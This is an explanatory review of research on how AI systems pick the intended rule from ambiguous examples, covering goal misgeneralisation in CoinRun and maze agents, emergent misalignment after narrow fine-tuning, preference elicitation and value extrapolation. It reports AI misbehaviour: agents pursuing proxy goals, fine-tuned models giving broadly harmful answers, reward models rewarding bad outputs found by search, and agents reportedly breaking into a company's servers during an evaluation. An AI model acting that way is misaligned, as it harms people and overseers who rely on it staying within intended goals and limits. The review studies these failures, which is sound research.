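| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, limit of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, limit of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With a limit of 50%, ACE and DivDis recognised birds about equally well, and the gap on the worst combination was well within the variation between runs. But ACE's other head learned a much cleaner rule about backgrounds than DivDis's did. This matters if the person might have meant either rule, and it makes the heads' disagreements a better guide to which cases are ambiguous.

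Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a benchmark similar to the diamond in the vault, where a system has to tell real successes from ones faked by tampering with the measurements. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on that task and was further behind on a second task about stories. The best method learned from cases where the measurements contradicted each other. ACE didn't need such cases, so it might still work against a system that never leaves traces of a failed attempt.

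Choosing the limit remains a weakness. The researchers suggest raising it until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they decided what counts as "noticeably" using information about the true rate that a designer wouldn't have. The heads can also learn to fit the labels while disagreeing about something irrelevant, such as whether the picture is blurred.

### Faces with words on them

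Armstrong's company had earlier built the HappyFaces benchmark for the same problem. Every smiling face in the labelled pictures has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word. A system has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words without knowing which one its designers want. Either could be the intended one, since someone might be building an emotion detector or a text reader.

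The final test uses all four combinations equally often. Two copies of the word classifier would average 75% on it, because both would get every word right and half of the expressions. Only scores above 75% therefore suggest that a system has separated the features. DivDis did best when the word contradicted the face in about half of the unlabelled pictures. The company reported that its own unpublished method reached 92.5% when only 10% of the pictures had this contradiction, and averaged 90.3% over contradiction rates from 0 to 30%. The published tests of ACE use other data, so they don't confirm these figures.

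Once a system has both classifiers, it can ask about one smiling face marked "SAD" and use the answer to choose between them for every later picture. A system that only flagged the picture as unusual would learn that picture's label and might have to ask again about the next one. But the benchmark is easier than most real tasks because its designers knew there were exactly two features to find. A system could even do well by sorting the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and using the labels to work out which two it had seen before.

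### Asking in words

A person who labels a picture helps the system choose between rules it already has, but a person who answers in words can also give it a new rule. If the robot asked "Is there anything old that you want to keep?", the owner could mention souvenirs before any were lost.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether a language model can find out what someone wants by asking. They point out that a person who enjoys articles about tennis may follow the professional game or may want a better serve, and that a few example articles may not show which. Their study involved 388 people and three tasks: recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a program should accept. In some groups, GPT-4 asked questions of one of three kinds:

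- New examples to judge, such as an invented article about fusion cooking.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health.
- Open questions, such as what hobbies the person has and why they like them.

Other groups wrote a description of their preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. Everyone had five minutes. The participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer, tracked minute by minute so that quick learning counted for more.

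The questions often produced more useful information than descriptions or labels did. Participants also found answering them less work, and some raised points they hadn't thought of. This is encouraging for preferences that people can put into words. But the researchers told GPT-4 to ask questions, so the study doesn't show whether a model would notice an ambiguous request on its own. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models can probably write better questions, but knowing when to ask is a separate skill, and a model that confidently assumes the wrong meaning won't ask.

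### Which distinctions are worth a question

The same study describes the aim as keeping the following total low:

α × cost to the person + β × disagreement between the system's answers and the person's.

The cost might be the time a person spends or the number of words they use, and α and β set how much each part matters. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but if the disagreement is an average over cases, it hides rare, serious mistakes. A robot that wrongly throws away one object in a thousand gets the same score whether the object is a newspaper or a souvenir.

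A simple calculation takes the stakes into account. If the system would be wrong with probability p, the mistake would cost L, and a question costs c, then asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

Suppose a question takes 30 seconds of the owner's time. If there is a 10% chance that the owner still wants a newspaper, and a new copy takes two minutes to get, the expected loss is 12 seconds and the robot shouldn't ask. If there is a 2% chance that the owner wants the old ticket, but they would spend ten hours to get it back, the expected loss is 12 minutes and the robot should ask.

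Disagreement alone doesn't provide these numbers. DivDis selects the pictures on which its heads differ most, even if nothing depends on the answer. Most rules like "grue" aren't worth a question because p is tiny, but the system needs a good prior to determine that. It also needs an estimate of L, which is part of what it is trying to learn about the person. Broad questions can help. "What would upset you most if I threw it away?" takes about as much effort to answer as a question about one ticket, and the robot can use the answer to learn where to be careful.

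### When the answers are unreliable

In the basic KWIK procedure, a single wrong answer permanently removes the true rule. If a person answers wrongly 5% of the time and the robot asks ten questions, the robot has a 40% chance of dropping the true rule. Lowering a rule's weight after a contradictory answer would be safer than dropping it.

Repeating a question also helps with careless slips, though it can take a lot of patience. Li, Littman and Walsh give a limit for estimating how often an uncertain answer is "yes". To get within ε of the true rate with a chance of failure of at most δ, the learner needs at most about

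ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

answers. For an error of at most 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that is 185 answers to one question.

Choosing between a few rules takes far fewer labels. Suppose a person labels 16 pictures on which two heads disagree, and one head is right about all of them. If the person has a 20% chance of mislabeling each picture, independently of the others, the chance that the wrong head matches more of the labels is less than 1%. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm, as with the cluttered rooms that a rater called tidy. Someone who can't see a distant bird clearly may guess its type from the water around it, and those labels would favor the background head. Asking about the most ambiguous cases may make this worse, since some of them will be hard for people too.

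Sometimes a person has no settled answer to a question. They may never have considered whether an old ticket counts as rubbish, and may answer "Shall I clear away this junk?" differently from "Shall I throw away your concert ticket?" A system could try both wordings and, if the answers differ, treat that as a sign that the person hasn't decided. It could then leave the ticket where it is.

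## Trained systems that follow the wrong rule outside training

Most trained systems never query a person about which of two rules the person meant. Researchers can find out which rule a system learned by training it on data that fit two known rules, then testing it on cases where the two rules give different answers.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin without hitting monsters or other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level.

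In the test levels, the coin was in a random place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, unlike the rewards that robots learned from comparisons of spoon-feeding attempts.

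An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin always at the end | 59.13% |
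| ACE agent that pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person picks the goal | 71.70% |

The trained agent did less than four points better than the script, and its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the whole difference. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

The last two agents used ACE, the method that looks for two rules that disagree on unlabelled cases. They explored 50 test levels without reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A single answer from a person was enough to choose between them. The company that owned ACE ran this test. It reported no score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses came from a wrong goal and how many from hard levels.

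### Why the skill carried over and the goal did not

Every training level had a different layout, so training rewarded a general ability to jump and dodge rather than a memorised sequence of moves. That ability worked just as well in the test levels. But the coin was always in the same position, so training never rewarded going to the coin more than going right.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that when training makes a wrong goal possible, an agent often learns it because it is simpler than the intended goal or because it gives the agent something to aim for more often. They illustrate the second reason with a maze where the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

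The two networks that make up the CoinRun agent seem to have learned different wrong rules from the same levels. The networks share some layers, but the actor chooses moves and the critic predicts future reward. The critic predicted high reward at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible, so it seemed to have learned "be at the wall". To test whether the actor followed the same rule, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, as the rule "go right" would predict.

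The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation, and says the agent goes to the coin's original location. That description fits the critic better than the actor. The difference has no effect in a normal level, where the agent cannot go beyond the wall, but it shows how hard it is to identify a system's goal from behaviour that several goals would produce.

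### How many exceptions are enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often, and randomizing it in more levels helped more. The training levels don't have to include every coin position. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere.

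Other tasks need more exceptions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that separated the true goal from a substitute. When a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, it kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Agents in the mazes with keys and chests also needed about 10%. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.

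One explanation is that ordinary training aims for a high average reward but stops slightly short of the best possible average. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per level by reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this agent, which will fail in almost every level where the cheese is elsewhere.

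Training can give rare levels more weight by favoring those where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent received. The corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret in ordinary levels and a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. If a second program keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, the mouse will train mostly on the levels it gets wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't lose much of the true reward by pursuing the substitute goal.

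Practical versions of this method only approximate the theory, but they usually did better than random sampling. All of them prevented the failure in the corner maze when 1% of levels separated the goals. The best one worked in all three kinds of maze even when only one level in 100,000 did, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward. In the task with keys and chests, a version that estimated this reward from experience did worse than random sampling.

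The method also assumes that the designers can generate levels that separate the goals and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both conditions are easy to meet in the cheese example. For a cleaning robot, someone would have to set up a room with clutter pushed under the bed and make sure that the reward there was low.

### What predicts the goal an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so its choice usually matched the training goal's colour rather than its shape.

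Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession, then tested which object each agent chose in 276 pairs. Some pairs included colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Brown and Young attribute this to their agents' convolutional image network, but Langosco's agents also used one. Langosco's result comes from a single pair of objects, and the average preference for shape may not hold for a particular pair. Brown and Young found that individual features differed widely in influence, with crosses the most influential and black the least.

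The agents' choices roughly followed a ranking of the objects, even though training had never involved a choice between two goals. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores.

Brown and Young explain the scores with a simple model of how each stage of training changes the value of each feature. In a simplified version, suppose the agent learns shapes three times as readily as colours, and training raises the value of its target until the total reaches 4:

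1. The agent trains on a red cross. "Cross" rises to 3 and "red" to 1.
2. It then trains on a black cross, which is already worth 3. Only 1 more is needed, so "cross" gains 0.75 and "black" gains 0.25.
3. If the agent now has to choose between a red ring and a black ring, red is worth more, by 1 to 0.25. The model predicts that the agent will choose the red ring about two times in three, although its latest training rewarded a black object.

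In the real agents, too, values from the first stage persisted, and a feature that was already valuable slowed the learning of any new feature that appeared with it. Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

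A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study also used one kind of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once. It is still a useful warning to designers that the goal an agent pursues in a new situation may come from a much earlier stage of training.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

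Language models learn from huge amounts of text before anyone gives them a task, so the rival rules they could learn usually concern the meaning of words. They can also learn from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested people and language models on sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum." The correct label, X or Y, depended on one of six features, such as whether the sentence mentions a human or whether it mentions an indoor place. The features were arranged in three pairs. With two examples and no explanation, either feature in a pair could account for the labels, and people and models mostly scored about 50%. However, people identified negation, as in "may not be in the film studio", correctly every time, while the models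 showed no preference for it.

The researchers then provided as many as 20 examples with the answers. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of showing which rule is correct, so an ideal learner would have only about a 3% chance of still being unsure after six. The best model, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, used the examples better than the human participants did, though people may have been tired or distracted. No model came close to the ideal learner. The largest model did well only after further training on human feedback, and the same kind of training made a smaller model worse.

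Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data happened to include ambiguous tasks. To test this, they took the large model without feedback training and fine-tuned it on 272 ambiguous sets of examples from four of the tasks. It then matched or beat the model with feedback training on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar examples in which only one feature varied did not improve it. This is good evidence that training on ambiguous examples teaches a model how to resolve ambiguity, much as a child can learn from earlier words which features of a new object matter. But every task had exactly two candidate rules and used templated sentences, and the models date from 2022.

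Finding the rule that the examples identify is a different skill from favouring the right rule when the examples fit several. The second is an inductive bias, which *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studies. One such bias is GPT-4's preference for the simpler of two logical functions. A model could be excellent at the first skill and still follow the wrong rule when a person gives only two examples and they fit more than one rule.

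### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

A model might learn different rules from the same examples depending on whether they appear in a prompt or in fine-tuning data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using artificial languages, so that no model could have seen the answers before. In one language, a grammar generated strings of digits by repeatedly replacing symbols, and the final step turned one symbol into either "31" or "123".

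The study tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 1,024 example strings. Countless grammars fit any finite set of strings, so there was no fixed pair of rival rules. A model succeeded if it gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with a few digits changed, which shows whether it had learned which strings belong to the language.

Fine-tuning usually worked better on new strings from the same language. On strings from other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the other language was close to the original. To compare inductive biases, Ghosh and colleagues measured whether both methods gave high probabilities to the same strings. The probabilities were similar while the models had only partly learned the language, but diverged as they learned it better. So two learning methods can both become accurate and still differ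 in which cases they rate as most typical.

In-context learning also depended much more on the choice of model and on the symbols used to write the language. Changing the symbols did not change a rule's form, so a learner that had learned only the form would not have been affected.

These results are weak evidence about concepts such as "tidy room". With meaningless digits, a model can't use most of what it knows from ordinary text, and that knowledge is probably what helps it most with human concepts. On a standard set of English sentence pairs, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did generalise better to new kinds of case, but they suspect that some models had seen that data before.

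### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it with other data, such as risky financial advice. Since every example in the financial data concerns money, "give risky advice about money" and "give harmful answers about anything" fit the examples equally well. The models partly follow the broader rule, giving harmful answers to some questions far more often than to others.

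Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated what predicts this unevenness. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models and a few smaller ones on narrow datasets, then used other language models to score their answers to up to 1,414 ordinary questions.

They found that, in most cases, a model's answers to other questions became more harmful during training as it fitted the narrow data better. Zhang and colleagues also varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, hoping to fit the financial data equally well with less harm elsewhere, but this made no meaningful difference. They tried this with only one model and one set of data. Every run also used the same examples, which gave the model no reason to prefer the narrow rule, much as a coin that never moved in training gave the CoinRun agent no reason to pursue the coin itself.

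Questions that the original pretrained model answered more harmfully also tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, but the average correlation was only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. A model's internal representation of a question before fine-tuning was a better predictor, accounting for between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were.

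Fine-tuning changed the representations of the training questions and of unrelated questions in similar directions, and the changes were more alike where those representations had overlapped more beforehand. This is consistent with the idea that a learner extends a label to whatever it represents as similar. But the evidence is correlational, and similar changes in representation don't necessarily produce equally harmful answers.

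One result doesn't fit the idea that the models simply learned "be harmful". The researchers collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most popular answers or the most disliked ones. The disliked answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the popular ones caused some. A model might therefore become harmful partly because new training weakens its earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain. If so, more safety training might be enough to fix it, whereas a model that had learned a broad harmful rule would need examples that count against the rule, such as good advice on other subjects.

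### A grammar rule carried from one language to another

In the sentence "The dogs near the house bark", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "house" is closer. A learner that had seen only sentences such as "The dogs bark" could not tell whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun before it. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence for the subject rule in one language affects which rule a model follows in another.

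They trained small language models on 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) of a first language, then on the same amount of English. They removed the English sentences that separated the two rules. In one condition, half of the first language's text consisted of sentences that supported the subject rule. In the other, the researchers had removed these too. The models then chose between correct and incorrect English sentences, where guessing would score 50%. These are the results on the main test, which used artificial sentences:

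| First language | Without evidence for the subject rule | With evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | 5.45 |
| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | 1.68 |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | 1.04 |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | 0.53 |

The evidence helped in every case, but very little when it came from a foreign language. On a smaller test with natural sentences, German evidence lowered the score by 2.54 points, so the gain from German is uncertain.

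Shared vocabulary predicted the outcome better than shared grammar. The researchers repeated the English-to-English experiment but gave every word a different code in the second stage. The grammar and sentences stayed the same, but the transfer clearly failed. The models' knowledge of agreement seems to have been tied to particular words. These models were far smaller than current ones and scored poorly even when both languages were English, so they had not learned much of a rule to transfer. Larger models may learn more abstract rules.

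Systems can sometimes learn the right rule without direct evidence for it. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks on grammatical rules that children learn even though they hardly ever hear a sentence that shows which rule is correct. For example, to turn "The man who is tall will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", not the first auxiliary verb, "is". Networks trained on only 10 million words did better than chance on such rules, but they improved more slowly than children as the amount of text grew. Adding biases inspired by human learning made the networks better at grammar overall but did not consistently help with these rules.

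### Does pretraining favour the intended rule?

A model that has read about tanks, coins and tidy rooms will probably guess what people mean by them in many ordinary requests. A current language model that read a description of the CoinRun levels would very likely consider that the coin was the goal of the game. The CoinRun agent had no way to learn that people usually care about coins.

The experiments give more limited support. Tamkin and colleagues found that a model with 175 billion parameters was poor at finding the intended rule after pretraining alone and needed further training on ambiguous examples to do better. The study by Yamaguchi and colleagues comes closest to comparing earlier training with and without the relevant evidence, and it found that this evidence helped only slightly across languages. None of these studies trains the same network with and without ordinary pretraining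 and then gives both versions the same ambiguous examples, so they can't measure the overall effect of pretraining.

Pretraining also makes new mistakes possible. An agent that has learned only from mazes can't adopt the rule "give harmful answers about anything", because it has no concept of harm or advice. A language model has both, so a few thousand examples about money can change how it talks about health. Its wrong rules are likely to be ones that people can recognise and name, such as "be reckless". That could make them easier to predict than a preference for yellow gems, but they can affect behaviour in far more situations.

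Pretraining seems to make a model more likely to learn the intended rule when the pretraining text included cases that distinguish that rule from its rivals, in words that the new task also uses. Without such cases, several rules may still fit the training examples, and a model with more concepts has more rules it could learn. Designers therefore need to test a fine-tuned system on subjects outside its training examples, for instance by asking medical questions of a system fine-tuned to give financial advice.

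## Extending a value to situations its examples never covered

When a system fine-tuned to give financial advice starts giving reckless medical advice, anyone who reads the advice can see that the system has learned the wrong rule. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed in the same way. Its designers already knew what they wanted, and they could have taught it to the agent by including training levels with the coin in other places.

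Some new cases don't have an answer yet. Suppose a household robot has learned from its owner what to keep and what to throw away. After her death, it clears the house and finds her diaries. Her son wants to read them, but her daughter wants to burn them. The owner's decisions about newspapers and souvenirs don't show whether she wanted privacy after her death, and more decisions of that kind wouldn't help. If the robot had asked her before she died, she might have had to decide on the spot.

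### When a concept's features come apart

In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, whose company developed ACE, describes a continuum of cases in which a concept's usual features no longer occur together. The easy end includes recognizing that a repainted car is still a car. The other end is ontology change, in which a system replaces the basic categories it uses to describe the world.

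Armstrong describes these changes formally by treating a model as a set of features with a probability distribution over their values. One model of a gas has pressure, volume and temperature as its features, while another has atoms bouncing around. Translating between them allows their predictions to be compared. If the predictions match exactly, the new model only adds detail, and if they differ slightly, it also corrects errors in the old one. Armstrong isn't sure this formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking. It is so general that he can easily construct examples where extrapolation succeeds or fails.

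Mass survived an ontology change almost intact. In Newton's physics, an object has a fixed mass m, and its momentum at speed v is mv. In special relativity, its momentum is

mv / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Physicists could use the word "mass" for m, or for m/√(1 − v²/c²), which grows with speed. The two differ by less than one part in a trillion for an airliner, but at 87% of the speed of light the second is about twice the first. Most physicists now use the word for m. However, anyone who knows the speed can calculate one quantity from the other, and both conventions give the same predictions for every experiment. In that sense, the old concept has one good extension.

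Armstrong counts both physical temperature and how hot or cold something feels as descendants of the older idea of hot and cold. A metal bench and a wooden bench left outside overnight have the same physical temperature, but the metal one feels colder. A system asked to keep a room warm would need to know which of the two its owner cared about.

Moral terms can be extended to new situations in several defensible ways that recommend different actions. Armstrong argues that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear in practice. Everyone who has these rights belongs to our species, which is also the only one whose members make laws together. If large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, they might have made laws too without belonging to our species. One rule could exclude them because of their species, another could include them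 because they make laws, and a third might give them different rights because they might not value everything that we do. All three rules fit the way people have applied human rights so far. Some of the fiercest disputes today concern embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is already unclear.

Armstrong's favourite example of a value being extended successfully is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who call this a success mostly share the values it led to. Armstrong accepts that judging whether a value has been extended well is itself a value judgement, which also has to be extended to new situations.

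### Why values are harder to extend than facts

Armstrong (2026) argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that a learner can refine or discard a factual concept but has to keep a value. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. A system told to avoid human suffering can't discard "suffering" because its new model of the world contains only particles. It has to work out what suffering is in terms of particles and keep avoiding it.

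Armstrong also distinguishes extending factual concepts from extending values by what a method has to produce. In both cases, the method starts with the system's current model and its observations. For factual concepts, it only has to produce new features that are useful for making plans. For values, it also has to produce a new goal, stated in those features. In a boat-racing game, for example, observation can show that going in circles earns the most points, but not whether the designers wanted that. Armstrong concludes that unlimited observation and computing power would settle the factual questions but not the moral choices.

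The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about ethics in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. People can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but this doesn't show that the settled opinion is right.

The asymmetry is less sharp than Armstrong suggests. People do give up moral concepts, such as the idea of honour that once obliged men to fight duels. Carlsmith expects good philosophy to revise some practices as well as extend them, as when someone who thought eating meat was acceptable decides that it is wrong. But people who give up a value choose to do so, whereas a machine that dropped one because it was hard to translate would be making that choice for them. Carlsmith also suspects that there may be no true answer about whether some scientific concepts still apply after an ontology change. Choosing whether to keep applying the concept hardly matters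 for mass, because it affects no prediction, but for human rights it determines how someone gets treated.

### The value generalisation programme

Armstrong's 2026 posts propose a research programme on value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have seen before. It has three parts, which the robot and the diaries can illustrate:

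1. Recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters to someone's values. The robot meets new things every day. A repainted hallway makes no difference to what its owner wanted, but her death does.
2. Select the concepts that bear on the situation. For the diaries, these might include privacy, inheritance and the children's grief. "Out of date", which worked for newspapers, is irrelevant.
3. Extend those concepts far enough to reach a decision, then repeat the process to criticise the decision, using outside feedback where possible.

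Armstrong argues that progress on any part would be useful. A system that could only recognise when a situation was new in a way that mattered to the value could stop before it did damage, and one that could also select the right concepts could ask a person a well-informed question. He wants to build the method into a system's goals from the start, because an AI that can work out what people would want may still pursue something else.

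New data can help a system find the relevant features. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes pictures that show either one handwritten 0 above another or one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve within a digit predicts the label equally well. If later pictures combine a 0 with a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it is between left and right. Unlabelled data can therefore show which features vary independently, but it can't show which of them a person values, which is the difficult part in the case of the diaries.

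The programme is vaguest about how a system should extend a value. Armstrong wants to draw on research into how human experts make sense of unfamiliar situations. When a reader asked for concrete examples, he replied that he wouldn't share all the details. Another reader asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation would let people test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. Such a proof would need a definition of extending a value well, which nobody has for cases like the diaries.

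Armstrong also has a commercial interest in the programme. He is looking for funding and would prefer to set up a company to sell the resulting systems. He says early results are promising and that his work on goal misgeneralisation has produced results that, as far as he knows, no other approach has achieved. His company's CoinRun test is public, but he gives no figures to support his claims about the newer work.

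Armstrong expects the research to make AI generally more capable, since a system has to learn a lot about the world before it can extend "smiling" to "happiness". This is one of his reasons for doing the research early, while systems are weaker, and for keeping it out of public journals. He proposes that an independent ethics board own the company's inventions and be able to block dangerous uses, and he admits that he doesn't expect to be immune to commercial pressure himself. The secrecy may be sensible if the research is as dangerous as he thinks, but it would also make his claims harder to check. He says that treating all these difficulties as one problem is a judgement call.

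### The plucked chicken

Armstrong supports his view that language models lack this ability with an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken, which fitted the definition but clearly wasn't human. Armstrong suggests that people would probably judge the chicken human if the same scene were described as Diogenes holding a small, pale fellow by the neck and calling him too stupid to be human.

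He tried this on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026. In his prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that he isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude answered that the fellow was human. It recognised the similarity to Plato's definition and recommended a plucked bird as a counterexample, but didn't consider that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

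This is weak evidence about how models extend values. "Fellow" usually means a person, as Armstrong acknowledges, and he doesn't report how people answered the same prompt. Many would probably have made the same assumption. One reader objected that people watching Diogenes see a chicken in full detail, while the model receives only a few words. A fairer test would give people and models the same text, then show both a picture.

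A system that applies the right values to a situation may still reach the wrong answer if the description it gets is misleading. Armstrong notes that someone could make slavery sound ideal by leaving out its central features. Noticing such an omission is part of selecting the relevant concepts, and it may require asking for more information.

### The case that language models already know enough

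In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models have made part of the problem much easier. He was responding to Yudkowsky and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. Barnett points out that GPT-4, then a leading model, generally did what people intended and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

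His argument depends on distinguishing three things an AI might do:

- Understand human values, which it could do without revealing what it knows.
- Specify human values, by giving people a usable judgement of whether any outcome is good or bad.
- Care about human values, by making them its own aim.

Barnett argues that GPT-4 was close to specifying values about as well as an average person could, at least in text, though he doesn't claim that it cared about them. By his account, MIRI replies that the argument was always about getting an AI to care. He answers that MIRI's researchers had also expected specification to be hard, and quotes a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

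Later writers have made stronger claims. *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that people in 2026 can convey to a computer both what they mean and what they actually want, which they could not do ten years earlier. One reader of Armstrong's posts argues that a language model learns its behaviour from human writing, so its values should extend about as far as people's do. In a situation that no society has faced, it would be uncertain, as people would. This reader relies on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

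Barnett seems right that specifying values for ordinary outcomes turned out easier than many people expected. But his standard, roughly human judgement, may be too low if a powerful system searches for whatever a model scores highest. Reward models that scored ordinary answers accurately still gave high scores to bad answers found by search. Human judgement might also fail on the results of so wide a search, but no one has ever had to judge them.

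### Representing a value and pursuing it

A system represents a value if it can work out what the value implies, and it pursues the value if those implications guide what it does. Someone can know exactly what honesty requires and still lie, so evidence that a system represents a value isn't enough to establish that the system pursues it.

Carlsmith similarly distinguishes a system's capability to extend concepts as people would from its disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability anyway and considers the disposition the main challenge. This is close to MIRI's position, though he is more hopeful that researchers can make progress on the disposition.

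Emergent misalignment is some of the best evidence that a model can understand a value without acting on it. Training on risky financial advice made models give harmful answers about other subjects, although they had very probably not forgotten what harm is. Another reader of Armstrong's posts cites a more dramatic case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. If asked, the agents would probably have said that they shouldn't break into a company's servers. This case is weaker evidence, though, because they were doing a hacking exercise and may have misjudged its limits.

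Asking people about new cases can't always replace an AI's own disposition to extend values well. Carlsmith gives the example of manipulation, where brainwashing is a clear case but emotional rhetoric is often harder to classify. Suppose an AI can predict that a person will call a planned message acceptable if it explains the message one way, and unacceptable if it explains it another way. The AI has to choose an explanation before it can ask, and that choice may itself be manipulative, so it already needs a concept of manipulation that covers the case.

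### How models judge unfamiliar moral cases

Published tests of moral judgement partly support Barnett's view. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) replicated an earlier finding that models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely matched people's. Small changes in wording made the match much worse. People rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. People also thought it wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats.

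This is probably because the original scenarios, or similar ones, were in the models' training data. But the study tested only four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are much less capable than current ones. People also agreed fairly clearly about the prisoners, so the models misapplied a concept that people had already settled, and better training might fix that error.

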